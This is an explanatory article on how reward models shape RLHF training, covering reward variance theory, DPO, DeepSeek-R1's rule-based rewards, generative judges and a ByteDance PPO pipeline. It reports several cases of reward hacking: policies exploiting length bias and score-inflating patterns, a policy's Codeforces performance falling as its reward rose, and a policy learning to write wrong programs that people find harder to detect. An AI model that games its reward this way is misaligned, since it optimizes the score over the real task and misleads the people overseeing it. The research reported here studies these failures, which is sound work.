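Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that developers should also measure reward variance. For one prompt, this is the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, over the responses that the policy is likely to write:

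V = average of (r(y) − mean score)²

Reward variance also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled at random from the policy, so it depends on the policy as well as the reward model.

Suppose a policy has three equally likely responses whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C. The policy has one adjustable weight for each response, and a softmax turns the weights into probabilities. The policy gradient for the weight of response y is

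π(y) × (r(y) − mean score)

One reward model scores responses A, B and C 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00, which is the correct order. The mean is 0.01, so the gradient for A is 1/3 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.0033. Another scores them 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1, which puts B and C in the wrong order. The mean is 0.367, so the gradient for A is 1/3 × (1.0 − 0.367) = 0.211, or 63 times as large. The table shows what happens if each training step adds the gradient to the weights.

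| Scores for A, B, C | Pairs in the right order | Variance | Probability of A after one step | Steps until A reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.01, 0.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 33.4% | about 136 |
| 1.0, 0.0, 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 | 40.7% | 3 |

The less accurate reward model moves the policy towards A much faster. Its mistake does a little harm, because C, the worst response, loses probability more slowly than B. After one step, C is at 30.1% and B is at 29.2%. If the policy could not produce A at all, the same mistake would train it to prefer C.

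### The theorem

Razin and colleagues proved that low variance slows training for language models in general. Let V be the average reward variance over the training prompts when training begins. The time that the policy needs to raise its average reward by a chosen amount γ is at least

c / V^(1/3)

where c depends on γ, the KL weight, the maximum length of a response, and how strongly the policy's next-token scores react to changes in its weights. If V is 1,000 times smaller and c stays the same, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy reward, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve by any measure.

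The theorem assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, that training follows the exact gradient, and that each step is infinitely small. Real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses, and PPO also clips its updates, so the theorem describes an idealized version of RLHF.

The proof begins by showing that low variance makes the gradient small. Choose a distance d from the mean score:

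1. Responses that score within d of the mean contribute at most an amount proportional to d, because the gradient depends only on differences in reward.
2. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining responses have a total probability of at most V/d². Rewards are bounded, so their contribution is at most proportional to V/d².
3. Setting d to V^(1/3) makes both limits proportional to V^(1/3), so the whole gradient is too.

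Razin and colleagues showed that a small gradient can't grow quickly once the policy begins to change, because the variance V grows at a rate of at most kV^(4/3), for some constant k. It follows that the variance can't become large before time 3/(kV₀^(1/3)), where V₀ is its starting value. Until shortly before then, the policy's weights stay close to where they began. With a KL penalty, the same argument applies to the penalized reward.

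A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The inaccurate model gives one good response a high score and all others low scores, and it ranks those others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible responses, it can rank as few as 0.2% of the pairs correctly. Training with this model is fast as long as the policy already writes the good response fairly often and the KL penalty is weak.

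Razin and colleagues showed that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. This does not imply that accurate reward models usually train policies slowly. The proof uses the same simplified kind of policy as the example, with a separate weight for each response.

### What rescaling can restore

The slow reward model in the example seems easy to fix. Multiplying its scores by 55 keeps their order and gives them the same variance as the other model's scores, and A then gains probability nearly as fast as it does with the other model. Many PPO programs already rescale rewards or advantages.

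Whether dividing advantages by their standard deviation helps depends on which advantages the program groups together. Suppose a batch contains two prompts, one with scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.00 and the other with 1.0, 0.0 and 0.1. If the program divides all the advantages in the batch by their common standard deviation, the best response to the first prompt gets an advantage of 0.03 and the best response to the second gets 1.99, so the first prompt still has almost no influence on the policy.

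GRPO instead divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's own scores. If it samples each response once, A's advantage is 1.22 with the first set of scores and 1.41 with the second, so the large difference in speed disappears.

However, rescaling can't separate a real difference from noise. Suppose a change in wording that doesn't affect quality can move a score by 0.02, which is twice the gap of 0.01 between A and B. Multiplying the scores by 55 raises the gap to 0.55 and the effect of wording to 1.1, so the wording still matters more. With the other reward model, the same change in wording would hardly affect A's lead of 0.9.

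Rescaling also doesn't help if the policy almost never writes the only high-scoring response, since GRPO learns nothing from a group with identical scores.

Larger scores also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. With a KL weight of 0.05, the best policy under the original small scores gives A only 40% of the time. After rescaling, it almost always gives A. This helps if the scores are right, but it also lets the policy move further towards any response the reward model overrates.

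Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that scaling up the rewards did not change their results. They suggest that sampling more responses per prompt might make scaling more useful, and that developers could train reward models to leave larger gaps between the scores of good and bad responses.

### Six reward models for one policy

To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, with several reward models. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, supplied the gold reward and labeled all the preference data. The researchers trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from other models. They made a sixth by dividing the gold reward's scores on half the prompts by 1,000, which didn't change how it ranked the responses to any prompt.

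The researchers put all the rewards on a common scale before training. The table shows each reward model's variance and its accuracy on the two kinds of response.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
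| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policies were trained with RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that uses the scores of other responses to the same prompt as a baseline. The shrunken gold reward raised the policy's gold score much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the proxies even worked better than training on the gold reward directly. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under the proxies and could fall because of reward hacking. Policies trained on the accurate reward models also reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

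The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with different SFT data and with a different gold reward. The next table shows the correlation between reward variance and improvement after one epoch, where 1 is perfect. The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy instead of variance alone.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Variance with accuracy, and gold gain |
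|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, different SFT data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia 1B, different gold reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Reward variance predicted well how fast the proxy reward rose, as expected from the theorem. It predicted real improvement much less well in three of the four experiments, and adding accuracy usually improved the prediction a lot. In the third experiment, the five trained reward models had similar variances, so a correlation with variance was hard to detect.

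In the first experiment, accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gold gain. This correlation means little, because the experiment used only six reward models and the researchers had deliberately made the most accurate one slow. They point out that the relationship depends on which reward models a study includes.

GRPO's rescaling should repair the shrunken reward. Razin and colleagues normalized rewards across all prompts together, which left half the prompts with tiny reward differences. GRPO would have enlarged those differences by rescaling each prompt's rewards separately. They tested GRPO only with ordinary public reward models, so the experiment with the shrunken reward is strong evidence about methods like RLOO but doesn't show that GRPO would have been slow too.

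### The best reward model depends on the policy

A reward model may give very different scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. In the third theorem's proof, one reward model gives a high score only to response Y, and another only to response Z, though both responses are good. A policy that often produces Y and almost never produces Z learns quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. The second reward model works better for a policy that often produces Z and almost never produces Y.

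Razin and colleagues looked for the same effect in practice by training several policies with four public reward models. The table gives the gains in gold reward for three of the policies.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia 1B after SFT | Llama 3.2 1B after SFT | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
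| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

A different reward model was best for each of the three policies, although the top two for Pythia were too close to separate. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score was best for only one policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was the least accurate, and those gains did not carry over to the gold reward. High variance only makes the policy change faster, and accuracy determines whether the change is useful.

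With GRPO, the best reward model still varied between policies, but RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its clear lead on the second policy. All four gains there were between 0.274 and 0.290, and differences that small are within the variation between runs.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Other studies disagree about how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) cleaned up Anthropic's public preference dataset and used it to measure the accuracy of many reward models that earlier projects had adopted without checking. Across three ways of using a reward model, it found that better reward models were better substitutes for human preferences.

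Frick and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and released them on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous responses. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that did worse in the votes.

The Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark is meant to resemble the conditions of training more closely. One part has 16,038 human choices between responses from 20 leading models. The other has 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses from a single model that are automatically checked for correctness. In the second part, a reward model has to distinguish between similar responses from one source, as it does in RLHF. The benchmark measures whether the response it scores highest gets better or worse as the number of samples grows.

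RewardBench 2 offers the clearest comparison because Malik and colleagues checked its scores against performance in two uses. They first had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and performance was 0.87. Liu and colleagues likewise found that higher RM-Bench scores went with larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics.

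They then trained one policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with PPO and 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to about the same average. That average was close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

Some reward models with top scores did much worse. They had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tülu model, or had learned from preference data with prompts unlike those used in PPO. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tülu models come from the same pretrained Llama, so a shared base model was not enough to prevent the poor results. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a successful reward model's training recipe to one's own policy instead of downloading the finished reward model.

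This agrees with Razin's result that the right reward model depends on the policy. The poor runs could be due to low variance or to errors on unfamiliar responses, and the PPO results don't distinguish between the two.

Unlike PPO, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a lead of 0.01 works as well as a lead of 1.0. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. In the three-response example, best-of-2 returns A five times in nine with either reward model. When the two samples are B and C, the accurate model picks B and the other picks C, so the final answer is C one time in nine with the accurate model and three times in nine with the other. The accurate model is therefore better for best-of-2, even though it was 45 times slower at training the policy.

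How much accuracy appears to help also depends on which reward models a study compares. If some are little better than chance, accuracy will separate them from the good ones, which may be why *Elephant in the Room* found a consistent benefit. Strong reward models differ less in accuracy, and variance or a mismatch with the policy can outweigh those small differences. The result also depends on the length of training, since an inaccurate reward model that improves the policy quickly can lead early and fall behind later. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization, because that experiment measured how far a policy could be optimized before its quality fell, not how quickly it reached that point.

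Reward variance can't explain every case. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Judges that wrote out their reasoning were more accurate on a fixed test than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered at once produced policies with higher peak ratings. The policies were trained with online DPO, which uses only the judge's choice between two fresh responses, so small score differences can't explain this result. The more accurate judges may have made more harmful mistakes on the policy's new stories. The cause remains uncertain because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and the ratings came from another language model.

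### When the policy's own responses mislead

These results suggest testing a reward model on responses from the policy it will train. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, October 2026) shows that such a test can also go wrong. The paper studies systems with separate verifiers for separate requirements. For a mathematics problem, one verifier might check the answer's format and another its correctness. A response succeeds only if it meets both requirements.

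Suppose a developer tests the format verifier by asking how often it scores a successful response above a failed one, counting ties as half. Let q be the share of failed responses that already have the right format. The result of the test is

(1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

A_own measures how well the verifier separates successes from responses with a bad format. A_cross measures how well it separates successes from failures with a correct format. A perfect format verifier has an A_own of 1, but its A_cross is 0.5 because it gives all correctly formatted responses the same score. Its test result is therefore 1 − q/2. As the policy learns the format, q approaches 1 and the result falls towards chance, even though the verifier hasn't changed.

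This happened on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Training raised the share of responses in the right format from 42% to 98% and the share of full successes from 30% to 65%. The format verifier's test result fell from 0.919 to 0.506, but its A_own was still 0.995. A worse format verifier can even do better on the same test if its scores happen to contain some information about correctness.

A developer who trusted the test might retrain a good verifier. The policy's latest responses would contain almost no format mistakes, so the retrained verifier could lose the ability to detect them. In an experiment with electrocardiogram data, retraining the component verifier on overall success made it worse, in every comparison, at judging responses that didn't come from the current policy. Keeping examples of the relevant failures in the training data prevented this decline.

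The result applies when a verifier that checks one requirement is tested against overall success. Cieślak and Łubiński don't claim that any existing system uses this exact procedure. A reward model that scores overall quality and is tested on human preferences doesn't have the same problem.

The example also shows that low variance isn't always a problem. If a format verifier gives 1 for the right format and 0 for the wrong one, its variance is 0.42 × 0.58 ≈ 0.24 before training and 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 afterwards. By then the policy has little left to learn about the format, so a weak training signal does no harm. Low variance is a problem when the policy's responses still differ in quality but the scores barely reflect the differences.

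## DPO, DeepSeek-R1 and generative reward models: changing the pipeline

The repairs described so far try to improve the reward model or the way PPO uses its scores. Other developers have removed or replaced whole parts of the pipeline. DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. DeepSeek-R1's training used rules instead of learned scores for tasks with checkable answers. Generative reward models still learn from preferences, but give their judgments as text.

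### The derivation of DPO

DPO needs no value model and no new responses from the policy during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the best possible policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y) = ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

PPO starts from the scores r and searches for π*. The derivation of DPO runs in the opposite direction, from a policy to the scores that would make it the best one. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

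r(y) = β ln [π*(y) / ρ(y)] + β ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Z is the same for both responses and cancels:

P(w preferred to l) = σ( β ln [π*(w) / ρ(w)] − β ln [π*(l) / ρ(l)] )

The last step is to put the policy in training, π, in place of π* and make the labelers' choices as probable as possible:

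loss = −ln σ( β ln [π(w) / ρ(w)] − β ln [π(l) / ρ(l)] )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss with β ln(π/ρ) in place of the score. Both responses are already in the data, so the policy and the reference model only have to compute the probability of each, and ordinary backpropagation can then train the policy.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred response, w, and halves that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the difference inside σ is 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69) ≈ 0.14, so the policy implies a 53% chance that a labeler prefers w, and the loss falls to 0.63. For that chance to reach 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to change from its starting value by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A one-point lead in score changes the ratio by the same factor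 in the best policy for PPO's objective at this β.

As in training a reward model, pairs that are ranked wrongly count most. Without this weighting, the method could make the language model degenerate.

In theory, DPO can represent any preferences that a reward model can, because preferences depend only on the differences between scores. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue.

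### Comparisons with PPO

DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three responses of how this can go wrong. In the example, labelers prefer A to B, and the reference model never writes C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy that minimizes DPO's loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

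The policy in the first row never writes B, which under DPO implies that labelers will always prefer A to B, so the loss is as low as it can go. The loss does not include C. PPO's objective covers every response the policy might write, and the KL penalty for writing C would be infinite because the reference model gives it no probability. The example shows only that DPO permits such a policy. A language model uses the same weights for every response, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C, and whether C becomes more likely depends on the network.

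*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods across many datasets and evaluations. DPO needs less computation, time and engineering. But PPO trains on the current policy's own responses, and it also uses a reward model, which a developer can improve separately, and a set of prompts that need no human comparisons. DPO has neither, so the paper also examined whether better reward models and different prompts explained PPO's performance. In Li and colleagues' ReMax experiments, PPO's win rate over the SFT model was ten points higher than DPO's, but this result comes from one model and one dataset.

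### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether removing the reward model also removes overoptimization, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three use the difference inside σ in DPO's loss, which acts as a margin between the preferred response and the other. DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches 1, and IPO's loss penalizes margins above or below 1.

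The researchers trained models of 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then declined. With a low β, most policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest policies overoptimized less than the smallest, and IPO overoptimized less than the other two methods.

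The law that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these win rates well. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well, and their best-of-n law has this form. The experiment is good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but it doesn't favor either formula.

PPO overoptimizes by finding responses that the reward model overrates. DPO can't find them this way because it never samples from the policy. It can fail because the comparisons don't determine the probability of any response outside them. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often, and one labeler prefers A while another prefers B. The loss is then lowest for any policy that gives A and B the same probability. This includes a policy that writes each of them half the time, but also one that writes each 5% of the time and an untested response C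 the remaining 90%.

A separate reward model's score for C would be just as uncertain, but the error would affect the policy only if PPO sampled C. In DPO, the uncertain score and the policy's probability are the same thing. The researchers checked this with a small recurrent network and a single comparison between two sequences. DPO, IPO and SLiC all lowered the probability of both sequences and moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences not in the data.

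In the summarization runs, too, the preferred responses became less likely during training. This wasn't harmful at first, since win rates rose before they fell. A developer can't detect the turning point from the loss or from how accurately DPO's implied scores rank pairs of responses, because neither bore much relation to the win rate.

DPO also inherits the length problem. Adding a correction for length changed the tradeoff between win rate and KL divergence, but policies still overoptimized.

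### Old responses and new ones

A developer can keep DPO's loss but train on fresh responses instead of a fixed dataset. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps. The researchers started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One copy of the model wrote responses to math problems while another was trained, and the researchers varied how often the first copy was updated with the second's weights. A program checked the answers, and each DPO training pair had one correct and one incorrect response.

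| Training | Updates before the writer gets new weights | Accuracy on Math500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | Never gets them | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% |

The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the last four rows are too close to rank, but offline DPO is clearly behind. The same program labeled the responses in every run, so offline DPO probably did worse because its responses were older. But waiting 100 updates worked as well as waiting for one, and it lets a developer generate many responses in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues cite *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* among earlier evidence that offline DPO performs worse than online methods such as PPO.

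Chat prompts have no answer to check, so the researchers used a learned reward model to pick the best and worst of several responses to each prompt. Online DPO again did much better than offline DPO, with a length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval more than 1.5 times as high, averaged over two judges.

Online DPO therefore reintroduces a separate source of judgments and, when that source is a learned reward model, the reward model's faults. Responses to chat prompts grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length, and the researchers had to correct for length when choosing which version of the policy to keep. Online DPO on chat prompts alone also lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on chat and math together instead raised it to 57.3%.

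### DeepSeek-R1's rewards

When a problem has a known answer, a program can compute the reward without preference data. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that DeepSeek trained largely this way. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a pretrained model without SFT and was trained with GRPO instead of PPO, so it needed no value model. For a math problem, the response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the software ran the code on a set of tests. The response earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

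The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues said they avoided learned reward models on such problems because they had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken more computing and complicated the pipeline.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and a reward rule that compares two numbers works equally well throughout training. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which was safer with this kind of rule than it would have been with a learned reward model.

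Rewards for correct answers did not make DeepSeek-R1-Zero a good general assistant. Its reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and it did less well at writing and open-ended questions. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added SFT and a reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance on programming.

DeepSeek also used two learned reward models with scalar outputs for general prompts:

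- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model from the company, judged each pair four times with the order of the responses randomized, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses.
- The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labeled safe or unsafe. It scored the reasoning as well as the final answer, while the helpfulness model scored only the answer.

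Each general prompt belonged to one of the two datasets, and only that dataset's reward model scored the responses to it, unlike in Safe RLHF, where every response received both a reward and a cost. The helpfulness labels came from DeepSeek-V3 instead of people, so any preference it had for a certain style could pass into the reward.

DeepSeek-R1's training used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. In one run with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell. Limiting the steps is a form of early stopping and does not correct the reward model's errors.

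The final stage raised DeepSeek-R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6 but its AIME accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The learned rewards probably account for much of the AlpacaEval gain, although the same stage included problems with checkable answers. A language model judged the AlpacaEval responses, so part of the gain could also reflect style.

### What a checker can miss

A program that checks answers applies the same criteria every time and gives no credit for length or bold text. Using one removes the errors that come from labelers and from fitting a reward model to their choices. But a language model can still pass the check without doing the task well.

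A correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning, especially when there are few possible answers. A policy that guesses on a four-option multiple-choice question earns the full reward a quarter of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues removed such questions for this reason, while DeepSeek included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options. The check can also reject a right answer written in another form, such as 2/4 instead of 1/2, or accept a wrong one because the reference answer is mistaken. For programs, the reward is only as accurate as the tests. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, a policy rewarded for passing the two simplest tests learned to write wrong programs that were harder for people to detect.

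Sometimes a rule measures similarity to a known solution. Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SoRFT*, kept PPO but replaced its reward model with rules for fixing software bugs. In one task, the policy names the files that need changes, and the program compares them with the files that the project's developers actually changed. The reward combines precision, the share of named files that are correct, and recall, the share of correct files that the policy named:

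reward = 10 × precision × recall / (9 × precision + recall)

The numbers 10 and 9 give more weight to recall. Suppose the real fix changed two files. A policy that names just one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and earns 0.53. A policy that names both along with eight irrelevant files has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, and earns 0.71. The longer list may be better if a later step can discard the extra files, but the rule encourages guessing and gives a low reward to a valid fix in a different file.

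Many tasks have no reference answer to compare a response with. Guo and colleagues excluded mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. For writing, they considered a reliable reward hard to build, and relied on supervised examples and a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. There are many good ways to write a letter of condolence, so a rule that rewarded similarity to one of them would have the same problem as ROUGE.

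Training on checkable tasks doesn't make up for this. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, the policy's score on Arena-Hard, a test of responses to user requests, rose from 27.8 to 34.9. Training on chat prompts with a learned reward model raised it to 50.4.

### Reward models that write their judgments

A generative reward model is a language model that gives its judgment as text. It typically reads a prompt and two responses, writes a critique of each response, and ends with a verdict such as "A". A conventional reward model outputs a single number directly after reading a response. The generative model can work through the problem in its critique before deciding, and developers can read that critique. However, it needs more compute because it generates many tokens for each judgment.

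Unlike a score, a verdict such as "A is better" doesn't show how much better. Verdicts on three pairs can also form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, whereas scores always put the responses in a consistent order. Because a verdict can depend on which response comes first, developers often have each pair judged in both orders.

The critique doesn't always explain the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. The rate of correct verdicts with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one 7-billion-parameter reward model. In mathematics, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning. Comparisons differ because they have only two possible verdicts, so a model can easily be right for the wrong reason.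 The flawed-critique rates may be somewhat too high, since another language model measured how closely the critiques matched, and a valid criticism that the human writer had not mentioned could count as a flaw.

This matters for training because developers commonly reward a generative reward model only for correct verdicts. Wang and colleagues also rewarded critiques that made the same main points as human critiques, and the verdicts became more accurate. Human critiques are expensive, so they trained a second model to predict this reward where no human critique existed. The critiques changed during training, so they had to keep updating the second model. It outputs a single number, which means the pipeline again depends on a learned scalar reward, now to train the reward model, and is again exposed to distribution shift.

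### When better judges train worse policies

In an October 2026 study, Raychev and colleagues found that judges that answered immediately usually trained better policies than more accurate judges that reasoned first. The study also examined what happens as training continues. It used online DPO to train policies with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes.

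In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 Elo points and had fallen to 501 by step 460. That gap implies that the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the later one about 85% of the time. Across eight matched settings, policies lost an average of 130 points from their peak when the judge reasoned and 60 when it didn't.

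Further training could make a judge more accurate but lead to a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved versions of a reasoning judge during its training and used each to train a policy. The version from step 250 agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of a fixed set of comparisons, and the version from step 300 agreed on 82.3%, but the policy trained with the step-250 version was better.

Using a larger judge helped more consistently. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that answered immediately, moving from a 4-billion- to a 14-billion-parameter judge raised the peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719. This agrees with OpenAI's earlier finding that larger reward models withstand more optimization.

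The effect of policy size is less clear. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues found that two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The results may be compatible, because a larger policy could reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

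These ratings are weak evidence of story quality. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained with an answer-only judge opened with the same line, yet the gold judge rated them highly. When a different language model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. The researchers also didn't test PPO or conventional scalar reward models, so the study can't show whether generative judges withstand optimization better than scalar ones.

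### PPO with a judge and checkers

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a pipeline at ByteDance that keeps PPO but combines several sources of reward. They trained models of about 25 billion and 150 billion parameters in these steps:

1. People write example responses for SFT.
2. A conventional Bradley–Terry reward model learns from human comparisons.
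3. A generative reward model learns to compare two responses and give a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that they are equally good.
4. During PPO, programs check tasks such as coding, and the generative model compares each of the other responses with a reference answer.

For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct answer. For tasks such as creative writing, the conventional Bradley–Terry reward model chooses the reference from several of the SFT model's responses. The Bradley–Terry model no longer scores the policy's responses, but its errors can still affect the reward. For example, if it favors long answers, the policy's responses will be compared with long references.

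Adding five million prompts to the original one million did not improve the results. On about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's responses scored above 0.5, meaning the generative reward model rated them better than the references. When the researchers read these responses, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Reward hacking was most severe in the responses with the highest scores.

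They responded by keeping only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts and starting PPO with programming, then adding mathematics, and then everything else. For the larger model, human ratings rose from 64.4 with PPO on the original prompts to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% gave worse results.

Performance also improved for different lengths of time under the three sources of reward. On tasks scored by programs, it improved throughout training. On tasks where the generative model had a correct answer to compare with, performance improved until about step 2,800. With the Bradley–Terry model, or a generative model using references that it had chosen, performance improved until about step 2,100, then declined. This order is consistent with firmer standards being harder to exploit. But each source scored different tasks, so the tasks themselves may explain part of the difference.

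### What laboratories have disclosed

DeepSeek used scalar reward models for part of DeepSeek-R1's training, but with GRPO instead of PPO. ByteDance kept PPO and replaced the scalar reward model with checkers and a generative model.

Neither report shows how common these choices are elsewhere, and researchers' descriptions of the field differ. Shen and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini still relied on reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO. Later that year, Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, called DPO and GRPO the standard methods. Both were general remarks in papers about something else, and Shen and colleagues were describing other companies' models. OpenAI did not name the algorithm or the form of the main reward in its posts about the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

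The 2026 evidence covers only how developers train generative reward models. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba say that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards had become the main method. This doesn't show how many of the assistants released in 2026 learned from a scalar reward model or from PPO.
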